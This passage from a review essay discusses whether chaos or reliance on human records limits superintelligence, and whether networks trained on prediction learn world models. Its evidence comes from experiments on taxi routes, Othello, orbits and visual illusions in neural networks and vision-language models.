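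The arguments so far concern forecasts from a single measurement. Heninger also infers a limit on skill, arguing that nobody can plan consistently well without prediction. His own description of professional pinball undermines this. The players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that bring it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. In a discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, the essayist Gwern Branwen objected that prediction and control are different problems, and pointed out that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

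Repeated measurement and correction can take the place of precision. Suppose someone can nudge the ball after every bounce. If the ball strikes near the centre of a disc, an error of 1 mm grows to about 5 mm by the next disc, which is still well within the disc's 2 cm radius. Another rough measurement and nudge corrects the error, so the ball can stay between the discs indefinitely. Branwen gives the example of fusion reactors, where fast controllers contain a plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. According to AI Impacts, this kind of control requires a controller that can push on the system in the same way as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and can do so within the Lyapunov time.

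Machines react faster than people and can meet that condition more often, but nobody can correct every eddy in the atmosphere. An agent that can't control the weather can still prepare for it in ways that don't depend on a long forecast, such as building a flood wall.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out much of what people already achieve, since chaos limits human plans too. The important unknown is how much useful regularity people have yet to discover, which the pinball calculation doesn't measure. AI Impacts reports a more limited claim by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that extra skill helps more with short-term goals, where detailed prediction still works, than with long-term ones, where the best available methods are rules of thumb.

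### Learning from what people recorded

Another argument for a human-like ceiling is that a system that learns from human writing and photographs may miss whatever people overlooked. A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared learning from text to playing pinball by telling someone else when to press the flipper. In this commenter's invented example, one document gives the risk of a medical condition from eating spinach as 30–70 per cent. A superintelligence that had read everything on the subject might narrow the range to 56–68 per cent, but would need its own measurements to do better.

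This is partly right, because no processing can recover what nobody recorded. A bias that everyone shares causes a similar problem. If the people who label the pictures of bumps and dents always answer "bump", a network trained to reproduce their labels will get every dent wrong, however large the network is. Adding more labellers with the same habit won't help. Labels from people who had touched the surfaces could teach the network to use the smudge instead.

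Taken together, records also contain more than any one of their authors knew. At four letters per token and 1 bit per letter, GPT-3's training text contains about 1.6 × 10¹² bits, or about 50 times what a person could take in over a century at 10 bits per second. When writers make independent mistakes, a system that compares their records can be more accurate than any one of the writers.

Instruments can detect things that human senses cannot. A network trained on spectrometer readings, for example, could tell apart mixtures of light that look equally white to people. An ordinary webcam is less help because it reduces the spectrum to three numbers, as the eye does. But people decide which instruments to build and where to point them, so there may be no data on questions that interest nobody.

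A system that learns by trial and error depends less on human records. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned from many human lifetimes of simulated play. A later program, MuZero, reached superhuman strength without studying human games. Branwen uses MuZero to answer the spinach example, arguing that nobody can always predict the winner from a position in a professional game, but that this uncertainty places no useful limit on how well a program can learn to play.

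Go is unusually well suited to learning by self-play, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won each one. Medicine offers neither advantage. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, a machine has to wait five years for the results, unless it can find an earlier sign that reliably predicts them. More computing may help it look for such a sign, but only patients' results can confirm that the sign is reliable.

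## Training experiments: does learning to predict recover what produces the data?

Training by prediction rewards a network for correct answers, however it reaches them. A network that predicts how an apple falls might represent gravity, or it might only continue the motion of a red patch. These two networks would differ on new questions, such as how the apple would fall on the Moon. A world model is an internal representation of what produces the data, and a system can use it to answer questions outside its training. Theorists disagree about whether success at useful tasks makes a system more or less likely to develop a world model.

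### Does fitness favour accuracy?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that natural selection pushes perception away from accuracy. Their interface theory compares perception to a computer desktop, where icons make the computer easy to use by hiding its hardware and software. Mark et al. (2010) point out that hiding this complexity also saves information, time and energy.

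*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary creature that sees only two shades of grey and does best on medium amounts of its food. As an invented example, suppose patches contain 1 to 6 units of food, all equally common, with payoffs of 0, 3, 9, 9, 3 and 0. An accurate creature sees 1–3 units as dark and 4–6 as light. Both shades have an average payoff of 4, so they don't help it choose. A second creature sees 3 and 4 units as light and everything else as dark. Its light patches average 9 and its dark ones 1.5. If each creature chooses between two random patches, the accurate one gets an average payoff of 4 and the other about 5.7.

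This advantage depends on having only two shades. An accurate creature with three shades, for 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 units, can learn to prefer the middle one, and it also averages 5.7. It outperforms the creature with two shades tuned to food if both also need the same material for nests, where more is always better. When choosing between two patches for nest material, it averages 4.4 units, while the creature tuned to food averages 3.5, which is no better than chance.

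Berke and colleagues replied to Hoffman in 2022 that an animal uses the same perceptual system to find fruit, avoid predators and choose mates, so a distinction that is useless for one goal may be vital for another. In their evolutionary simulations, having many goals favoured accurate perception.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, gives a more general result from Hoffman's group. It compares a strategy that estimates the true state of the world with one that only maximises expected payoff. Suppose a signal leaves a 60 per cent chance of a payoff of 2 and a 40 per cent chance of a payoff of 12, and the alternative is a certain 4. The truth strategy considers only the more probable state, where the payoff is 2, so it takes the 4. The fitness strategy calculates an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6 and takes the gamble. But a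 system that represents both possible states with their probabilities also gets 6. The truth strategy loses because it ignores the less probable state, so the result is not an argument against representing the world.

Prakash and colleagues also count payoff functions. There are 10 billion ways to assign one of ten payoffs to each of ten amounts, and only 92,378 of them have a payoff that never falls as the amount rises. This share shrinks towards zero as the numbers of amounts and payoffs grow, so they conclude that selection almost surely makes perception inaccurate. But the count gives equal weight to functions in which neighbouring amounts have unrelated payoffs, which must be rare in nature. *Objects of consciousness* responds to a critic who objects that truth serves fitness when a tiger is charging. The danger does rise steadily as the tiger gets closer. As the example of the creature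 with three shades shows, accurate perception can be an advantage even when the payoff rises and then falls.

### What a flexible agent has to know

A falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the needle is low will choose well until a child starts moving the needle by hand. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent whose choices stay good under enough changes of this kind must have learned what causes what.

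Their proof recovers the agent's knowledge from the points at which its choices switch. Suppose an umbrella is worth carrying if the chance of rain is above 1/5. An observer tells the agent that rain is certain with probability q, and that otherwise the weather will take its natural course, with an unknown chance of rain r. If the agent starts taking the umbrella at q = 1/9, then:

1/9 + 8/9 × r = 1/5, so r = 1/10

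The agent's choices show that it rains naturally a tenth of the time. If moving the barometer's needle doesn't change those choices, they also show that the needle doesn't cause rain. For slightly suboptimal agents, the error in the recovered causal model grows in proportion to their losses.

The theorem assumes that the agent makes good choices under a very large set of known changes, that its best choice depends on the environment, and that its decision doesn't affect that environment. It also excludes a few finely balanced cases. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment.

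In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goals instead of its environment. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with an unknown probability p. A robot can succeed in either of two ways. It can press button A and then push the door 100 times, with the door opening at most k times, or it can press button B and have the door open more than k times. Its first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely. If it switches from B to A when k reaches 70, p is about 0.7. Repeating this for every situation and action gives a model of the whole environment, with an error of at most:

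√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the goal, about 201 for the door, and δ is the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible success rate. With δ at 10 per cent, the estimate of 0.7 is accurate to within 5 percentage points. For a door that opens once in 1,000 pushes, the possible error is more than three times the probability, so even a capable agent may not know about rare events.

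This proof assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent sees completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. The result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the environment's probabilities, even if every choice is optimal.

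They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. This is encouraging, but a result from such a small environment is weak evidence about the real world. *World Models in Pieces (2026)* shows that when an agent is competent at only some goals, there can be gaps in what its behaviour reveals about the environment, because a different environment could explain the same behaviour equally well.

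The theorems and interface theory are compatible because an agent needs an accurate account of its surroundings to succeed at many long or changing tasks, but a creature with one fixed goal can manage without one. Richens and colleagues add that their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### The map inside a taxi network

A network trained to predict sequences doesn't obviously meet the conditions of either theorem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network recovers the rules behind its data if it always identifies exactly which next symbols are possible. Near-perfect performance is much weaker evidence that a network has recovered the rules. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program that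 ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

To test real networks, they used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. One network learned from shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another learned from shortest paths after random changes to the lengths of the streets, and another from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, but they did very differently on harder tests:

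| Training routes | Same-place score | Different-place score | Valid routes with 10% random detours | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The same-place score measures whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. The different-place score measures whether it identifies the continuations that are legal from one place but not from another. Network size doesn't explain the differences. The network trained on altered lengths was as large as the one trained on random walks and 17 times as large as the one trained on plain shortest paths, but it handled detours no better than the small one. Varied routes probably made the difference, although the random-walk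 network was also trained on three times as many routes as the other large network.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the street map implied by 6,400 journeys from the random-walk network. The map included streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network had no coherent map.

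Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. For each intersection, they computed how the network's average activity there differed from its activity elsewhere. These patterns identified 99.6 per cent of intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy on new routes. The network also used these patterns. When they replaced the pattern for the taxi's location with that of an intersection next to the destination, the network could output the move that would finish the journey from there. This worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test.

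The model also represented the streets between intersections. After the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern and entered a move, the correct next intersection's pattern grew most for 77 per cent of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93 per cent.

The network makes errors when it confuses one intersection on this map with another. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the network's internal state. On long journeys far from the destination, which were very rare in training, the signal for the current location weakens and the pattern for a wrong intersection can take over. The network then proposes a turn that would be legal elsewhere. Removing the interfering activity cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of error. This interference probably also explains why random errors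 produced a better map, since the network's own errors are systematic confusions between particular places.

The same-place score is misleading for a similar reason. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network represented the correct shared intersection, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed because the continuations were long enough for errors to occur later. The 2024 conclusion was therefore too strong for the random-walk network. Their detailed analysis doesn't overturn that conclusion for the networks trained on shortest paths, which break down after far fewer detours.

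Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many confusions between intersections are harmless. This arrangement is also relevant to interface theory, because usefulness shapes the patterns even though they preserve the map.

### Board games

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks on move sequences from the board game Othello, without showing them a board. A simple program could read the position of the pieces from a network's internal activity, and altering that activity changed the network's moves to fit the altered position. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that such programs work better when researchers label the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

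The training data mattered here as well. Vafa and colleagues adapted their two place tests to board positions. The network trained on artificial games scored well on both tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, but the one trained on championship games did neither. Strong players avoid most of the positions that would reveal the rules, much as shortest paths avoid most wrong turns.

A network can also represent a board well enough for the task it learned but fail to use that representation for a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave networks a little further training on new tasks that depended only on the board. The networks often gave different answers for the same position when different moves had led to it. When the researchers trained a network to report the whole board, its mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged,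 so it had kept the parts of the board that mattered for predicting the next move.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the best-known experiment of their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next position. For solar systems that were not in its training data, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

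They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law of gravitation gives as:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Even after training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, a program searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. It found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

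This is good evidence that predicting orbits doesn't automatically produce a general law of force. Kepler also predicted orbits well, using ellipses, before Newton explained them. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit and shows up only in the Sun's slight motion. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.7 million kilometres, while the network received positions rounded to steps of about 2 million kilometres. If the input doesn't reveal the masses, part of the network's failure is due to the limits of the data.

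Missing masses don't explain the formulas that leave out distance, which the network could calculate from the positions. They also don't explain its poor results on other functions of the planets' state, where it often gave similar answers for very different orbits.

The rest of the failure looks fixable. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into a network's design and recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data. But that network started with a much better prior, so its success doesn't show that a general-purpose network would learn the law with more training.

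### Shortcuts and the cost of exceptions

A predictive shortcut is a cue or rule that predicts well in familiar cases without reflecting what produces the data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues collected many examples from image recognition. Networks that recognised cows on grass failed when the cows stood on a beach, because the networks had relied partly on the grass. Another network judged whether chest X-rays showed pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken them.

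Such shortcuts are more likely because of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple predictive features first, even if a more complicated feature would be more reliable. Once the simple feature has removed most of the error, the remaining error does little to drive learning of the complicated one. Simple features don't always prevent later learning, though. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network learned legal turns and the direction of the destination first, then precise location with further training.

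Dittrich and Kinne argue that shortcuts lead to large prediction losses when conditions keep changing, because each exception adds to the total. Suppose the background correctly indicates whether an animal is a cow in 95 per cent of pictures, and a network assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the answer the background suggests. With the usual logarithmic penalty, the network loses 0.29 bits per picture on average. In a new collection where the background is right only half the time, it loses 2.2 bits per picture. If a rule based on the animal's shape would still lose only 0.29 bits per picture but takes 10,000 more bits to describe, its description and prediction losses together come to fewer bits than the shortcut's after about 5,200 of the new pictures.

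This reasoning works only if training includes the new conditions. If every cow in the data stands on grass, the shape rule's extra complexity never leads to better predictions. Dittrich and Kinne also expect the winning rule to match the actual causes only when the changes act like experiments, altering one part of the environment and leaving the rest alone. A model trained on passively collected pictures may never learn to separate two causes that always occur together.

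The experiments above support the importance of varied data more clearly than that of scale, and a test of language models gives mixed evidence on scale. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues asked models to work out where three people were sitting from a series of clues. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21 per cent on a version of the same-place test, in which two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. Between smaller and larger versions of the same model, this score rose from 18 to 25 per cent for Llama 3 and from 21 to 53 per cent for Qwen 1.5. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't describe current systems. They do show that a model can perform a task perfectly and still answer closely related questions inconsistently, and that a larger model doesn't always correct this.

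### When models agree

If prediction tasks lead networks to represent the structure of the world, different networks should come to represent it in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). To compare an image model with a language model, they gave one a set of pictures and the other the captions, then checked whether the items most similar inside one model were also most similar inside the other. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the scores remained low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that the most similar items are all the same in both models.

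Dittrich and Kinne review evidence that networks trained to recognise objects predict a substantial part of the activity in the corresponding visual areas of macaques. They take this as a sign that efficient prediction under changing conditions leads brains and networks to similar solutions. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that brains and networks process similar images, perform similar tasks and share some design features.

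Agreement between models is evidence about the world only to the extent that the models could have disagreed. Two networks trained on labels from people who always answer "bump" will agree perfectly while mislabeling every dent. Many language models learn from much the same internet text, and people wrote the captions that link this text to photographs, so the models could agree because they learned the same human habit just as easily as because their data came from the same world.

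Dittrich and Kinne propose separating these explanations by keeping the networks' design and basic data the same while varying the range of changing conditions they encounter in training. If accuracy on familiar pictures accounts for all of a network's similarity to the brain, the simpler explanation is enough. If networks that have coped with more of the changes an animal meets are more brain-like than others with the same accuracy, and make fewer errors under new conditions, that would favour the explanation that the world imposes a common solution.

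## Illusion experiments on artificial networks

Shared errors are better evidence that two systems use a common method than shared correct answers are. Two networks that work differently may both judge unequal lines correctly because the lines are in fact unequal. If both judge equal lines as unequal and pick the same one as longer, the lengths can't explain their agreement. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) compares an illusion to an error message, from which a programmer can learn more than from a test the program passes.

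An illusion reveals an assumption that usually serves a visual system well but fails for a particular picture. People keep seeing the illusion after they learn the truth, as with the Müller-Lyer lines, so it isn't simply a mistaken belief. Any test on a machine also has to distinguish questions about a figure's actual features, which a ruler or light meter would record, from questions about its apparent features, which observers report. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction. For the Müller-Lyer figure, "the lines are equal" is correct about the actual features, and "this line looks longer" is correct about the apparent ones.

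### Motion in a still picture

The rotating snakes pattern, by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka, is a still picture of rings of coloured segments that seem to turn. Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues tested it on a network called PredNet in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018). PredNet's design follows predictive processing, with each layer predicting its own input and passing on only the error. The researchers trained it, without labels or illusions, to predict the next frame in about five hours of video from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World.

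The researchers first gave the network 20 frames of a turning propeller and had it generate the next frames. A program measured the motion between the generated frames and detected rotation in the right direction. The researchers then entered the same still picture of the snakes 20 times. The generated frames again contained rotation, in the direction people see. In a picture with four rings, some turned clockwise and others anticlockwise, as they appear to for people. A control picture with the same colours in a different order, which looks still to people, produced very little motion. The illusion appeared only after about 400,000 training frames, ten times as many as the network needed to reproduce the propeller's rotation.

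Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) later tested such networks on 1,500 images in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*. The networks clearly separated a group of illusions from the other images, which included ordinary paintings and photographs.

These results made predictive processing a plausible explanation of the human illusion, but later work weakened the case. Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the effect but found that it varied between trained copies of the network and didn't consistently match measurements on people and neurons. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, obtained the illusion from a model that requires no training. Its standard motion detectors each compare the brightness at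 one point with the slightly earlier brightness at a neighbouring point. The model adds up the detectors' outputs, which level off when the signal is strong. It also predicts weak motion in the opposite direction for certain shades of grey, which people report seeing.

*Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions*, a conference abstract on ten motion-estimating networks, notes that no single explanation of the Rotating Snakes illusion is generally accepted. Results from PredNet show that learned prediction can produce the illusion, but not that it does so in people.

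### How ordinary photographs could teach an illusion

In 2019, Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that convolutional networks, like people, can be susceptible to visual illusions. Yang and colleagues describe similar responses to brightness and size contrast in networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs. One of their explanations is that the same assumptions help both networks and people process natural images.

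Brightness shows how this could work. The brightness of a patch in a photograph depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share of it the surface reflects. To recognise a grey coat in both sun and shade, a network has to allow for the light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surfaces reflect half the light on average, so the network can estimate the light as twice the average brightness of the surroundings. It then sees two patches that both have a brightness of 40:

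| Brightness of surroundings | Estimated light | Estimated share reflected |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 40/50 = 80% |
| 100 | 200 | 40/200 = 20% |

When two patches are equally bright but the first has a dark background and the second a light one, the network treats the first as nearly white and the second as dark grey. This would be a good estimate in most photographs, but it is wrong when the patches are identical grey squares printed on the two backgrounds and lit by the same lamp. People make the same error, known as simultaneous contrast.

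Yang and colleagues also suggest that systems with limited capacity emphasise edges, because edges are especially informative, and that this exaggerates contrast. The exaggeration can be useful. For example, Mach bands, an illusion that sharpens the boundary between two similar shades, help radiologists look for faint lesions.

A network can also learn an illusion directly from people. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Kubota and colleagues trained convolutional networks on human judgements of illusions. The networks learned to reproduce the judgements and sometimes exaggerated them. Such a match is not evidence that a network arrived at the human method independently. The same problem applies to VLMs, because their training data include the famous figures and explanations of what people see in them.

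### Telling a model the truth

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tried to separate the effect of the picture from knowledge of the figure. He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, each in a normal, a reversed and a control version. For example, if the normal Müller-Lyer figure has the spreading fins on the top line, the reversed version has them on the bottom line and the control has no fins.

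He tested two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with step-by-step reasoning off and on. He showed each model every image with eight kinds of instruction, each worded three ways, and repeated every combination 16 times. This gave 460,800 one-word answers.

One instruction asked for the physical fact, such as which line is actually longer. The other seven asked how the figure looks. One of these was a plain question, and the rest first gave the model some information:

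- a warning not to be fooled by appearances
- that the figure is an illusion
- what kind of illusion it is
- the name of the illusion
- the true answer
- a false answer

The choice of question made a large difference:

| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about looks, after hearing the truth | Direction measure after hearing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, reasoning off | 13% | 71% | 55% |
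| Haiku, reasoning on | 3% | 81% | 77% |
| Sonnet, reasoning off | 0.4% | 89% | 81% |
| Sonnet, reasoning on | 0.6% | 87% | 85% |

Of all the information about the figure, only the warning made illusion answers about looks less common.

The direction measure is necessary because the share of illusion answers can mislead. "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" encourages a model to name a line, and the model may simply prefer the word "top". For the 13 illusions that offer a choice between two sides, Watanabe therefore calculated:

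D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

Watanabe combined the normal and reversed versions. A model that always answers "top" agrees with the illusion in only one of the two versions, so it scores 50 per cent. A model whose answers follow the fins scores 100 per cent. Sonnet with reasoning scored 85 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 74 to 96), while Haiku without reasoning was close to chance. Answers of "same" don't count towards D, so a high score can rest on few answers. He therefore counted an effect as driven by the picture only if at least a tenth of the answers named a side.

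When falsely told that the side opposite the illusion was larger, the models still mostly chose the illusion's side, with D between 81 and 87 per cent. Sonnet tended to accept the false statement on control images, where 84 per cent of its answers that named a side agreed with it, so the illusion figures influenced Sonnet more than the statement did.

This is good evidence that the models weren't repeating one memorised answer for each figure, but they could still have memorised a rule. If a model's training text included the fact that spreading fins make a line look longer, the model would only have to detect the fins to answer like a person on both the normal and the reversed version. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. Illusions whose effects nobody has published would be a better test.

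Watanabe also tested only one developer's models, limited their answers to one word, and collected no human data. Human data are needed because a drawing may fail to produce the expected illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues discarded their own version of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, because only 28.9 per cent of participants saw a difference. Sonnet showed no reliable Ponzo effect in Watanabe's study, but without human data, the cause could be either the model or the drawing.

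### Illusions where there are none

The other 12 illusions use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on control images from the share on illusion images. The difference should be large if the answers result from the picture's effect.

For four figures it was about zero or negative. The Fraser spiral consists of circles that look like a spiral because they are drawn as twisted cords. Without the twist they look like circles, but the models still reported a spiral in at least 94 per cent of calls. They also reported motion in versions of the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern that do not produce the illusion. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs suggest a triangle that is not drawn, and the models reported one in at least 90 per cent of calls even when the notches faced outwards.

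The rotating snakes were a fifth such case, but only for Haiku. Both models nearly always said that the control rotated. But on the illusion images, Sonnet with reasoning gave the expected direction in 99 per cent of its answers to the plain question, while Haiku gave the same direction whichever way the pattern ran. In a check before the main experiment, the models named the illusion and its typical answer in their summarised reasoning before they responded.

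Ullman had found a similar pattern in older models. He altered ten famous illusions so that nothing deceptive remained. For example, he replaced the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit with an ordinary duck. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of the altered pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when the question began by calling the picture a visual illusion. Ullman scored the answers himself and assumed that people would have no trouble with the altered pictures.

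Shinozaki and colleagues checked that assumption with 52 people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one has small circles around it and the other has large ones. The researchers also made a fake version in which the circle that looks larger really is larger. Across 14 kinds of illusion, GPT-4o correctly answered both how the features actually compared and how they appeared to compare for 75 per cent of the genuine figures, compared with 62.5 per cent for people. On fake versions of the figures it had got right, its score fell to 14 per cent, while people scored 100 per cent. GPT-4o usually answered that the features were equal. Claude 3.5 failed in the same way, but it did about as badly after the researchers removed the surrounding shapes, so it may just have been poor at comparing the features.

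Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, measured how much of the failure comes from the familiar pattern. They tested 15 models on 27 illusions. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 91.7 per cent right on the original figures, but only 4.5 per cent after the researchers had introduced a real difference. On matching pictures without the parts that cause the illusion, it fell from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent. The ratio of the two drops is:

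(91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) ≈ 2

The familiar pattern made the drop about twice as large, although GPT-5 also missed many differences in plain pictures. The ratio was 0.13 for the smallest Qwen model, which suggests that weak vision was its main problem.

When GPT-5 was told to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its score on altered size illusions rose by 64 percentage points and its score on the originals fell by 84. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model could see the differences once it stopped relying on memory. But its scores would also change this way if the instruction merely made it answer "different" more often, whatever the picture showed.

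Developers have since replaced these models, but the results reveal a gap in Watanabe's study of newer ones. The two sides were physically equal in all his two-sided illusion images, so "same" was always both the right answer to the question about the physical fact and the well-known answer to the illusion. He included real differences of 10 per cent only in control images. Sonnet identified these in 99 to 100 per cent of cases, so it can compare lengths and shades, but the study doesn't show whether it would notice the same difference with the fins present.

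### An illusion that networks lack

After watching stripes drift to the right for a while, people see a stationary object slightly to the left of its true position. *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) compares this motion aftereffect in people, monkeys and artificial networks. The study appeared in *Current Biology* in October, when Neuroscience News covered it in *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026).

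Twenty-two people watched drifting stripes, saw an object for a tenth of a second, and clicked where its centre had been. Their answers after leftward and rightward motion differed by an average of 0.33 degrees of visual angle, or about 3.5 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps to recognise objects. They trained a simple program to estimate an object's position from neural activity recorded before the macaques saw any drifting stripes, then applied it to recordings made afterwards. Its estimates differed by 0.84 degrees between the two directions of motion, although the image was the same. When the shift in these estimates was tested separately for each direction, it was statistically significant only after rightward motion.

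Five image-recognition networks showed almost no shift, which was predictable because such networks keep no trace of earlier images. The researchers added simulated fatigue, which weakened the units' responses over time, but the shift remained below 0.002 degrees. Two networks that process video, ConvRNN and SlowFast, were a fairer test. ConvRNN showed practically no shift. SlowFast shifted in the same direction as people, but by only 0.019 degrees, about a seventeenth as much.

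The result for SlowFast may depend on details of the test. *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT*, an earlier conference abstract by Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2024), reported that SlowFast had a bias similar to the monkeys'. Neither study tested VLMs, so the news headline's claim about "AI vision" goes further than the evidence.

The researchers produced the shift by transforming the networks' internal activity in the way that motion had changed the monkeys' neurons. This shows that the networks' features can express the shift, but not how a network would come to produce it. Yakubovskaya and colleagues suggest that the human bias is a by-product of useful adjustment to recent input, and that networks need similar adjustment for robust vision. They didn't test whether adding this adjustment to networks improves any other ability. The networks' answer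 is better for measuring where an object is in the image.

### From a shared illusion to a shared method

Ullman argues that if a system could have learned many different methods and still shows a human illusion, it may have learned a method like the human one. By Bayes' rule, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more often networks with a human-like method show the illusion than other networks do. To use invented numbers, if networks with a human-like method show it 90 per cent of the time, and other networks show it 45 per cent of the time because they have memorised the figure or use a simpler mechanism, the illusion favours a human-like method by only 2 to 1. A network might also match details that its training data don't describe, such as the shades of grey at which the snakes reverse. If networks with a human-like method do so 90 per cent of the time and others only 5 per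 cent, the evidence favours a human-like method by 18 to 1.

A machine that uses the same method as biological vision need not be limited in what it can measure. In the example of the two grey patches, the image file still contains the value 40 for both. A program can report that the values are equal and also that the patches probably show surfaces of different shades. The illusion would limit only a system that kept the estimated shades, discarded the original values and could not examine the image again.

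Changing the input can also help. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes a method that edits a picture to remove the illusion before a VLM compares the shapes. The edit must leave the measured feature unchanged, because otherwise an accurate answer about the edited picture could be wrong about the original.

Reasoning can also rely on a measurement that contradicts appearances, as when a person measures the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler. But it is useful for a machine to represent how things look as well. Shinozaki and colleagues point out that someone who asks about "the larger red circle" in the Ebbinghaus figure means the one that looks larger, and a model that had only the measurements couldn't identify that circle.

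## Experiments on handling many items at once

Most illusions involve only a few shapes, but in a crowded picture the viewer has to keep track of which features belong to which object. In work published in 1980 and 1982, the psychologist Anne Treisman and her colleagues found that people can fail at this when they are hurried or distracted. After a glimpse of a green square and a red circle, they may report a red square. This is a binding error, in which the viewer assigns one object's feature to another.

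Treisman also studied visual search. A green circle among red circles stands out immediately, and adding more red circles doesn't slow people down. A green L among red Ls and green Ts shares its shape with the other Ls and its color with the Ts. People take longer to find it as the number of letters grows, which suggests that they check the letters one by one. If they have to answer quickly, they make more mistakes instead. Counting is limited in a similar way. People can recognize the number of objects at a glance when there are no more than about four (as many as six in some studies), but they have to count the objects in larger groups one at a time.

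### Early VLMs and hurried human vision

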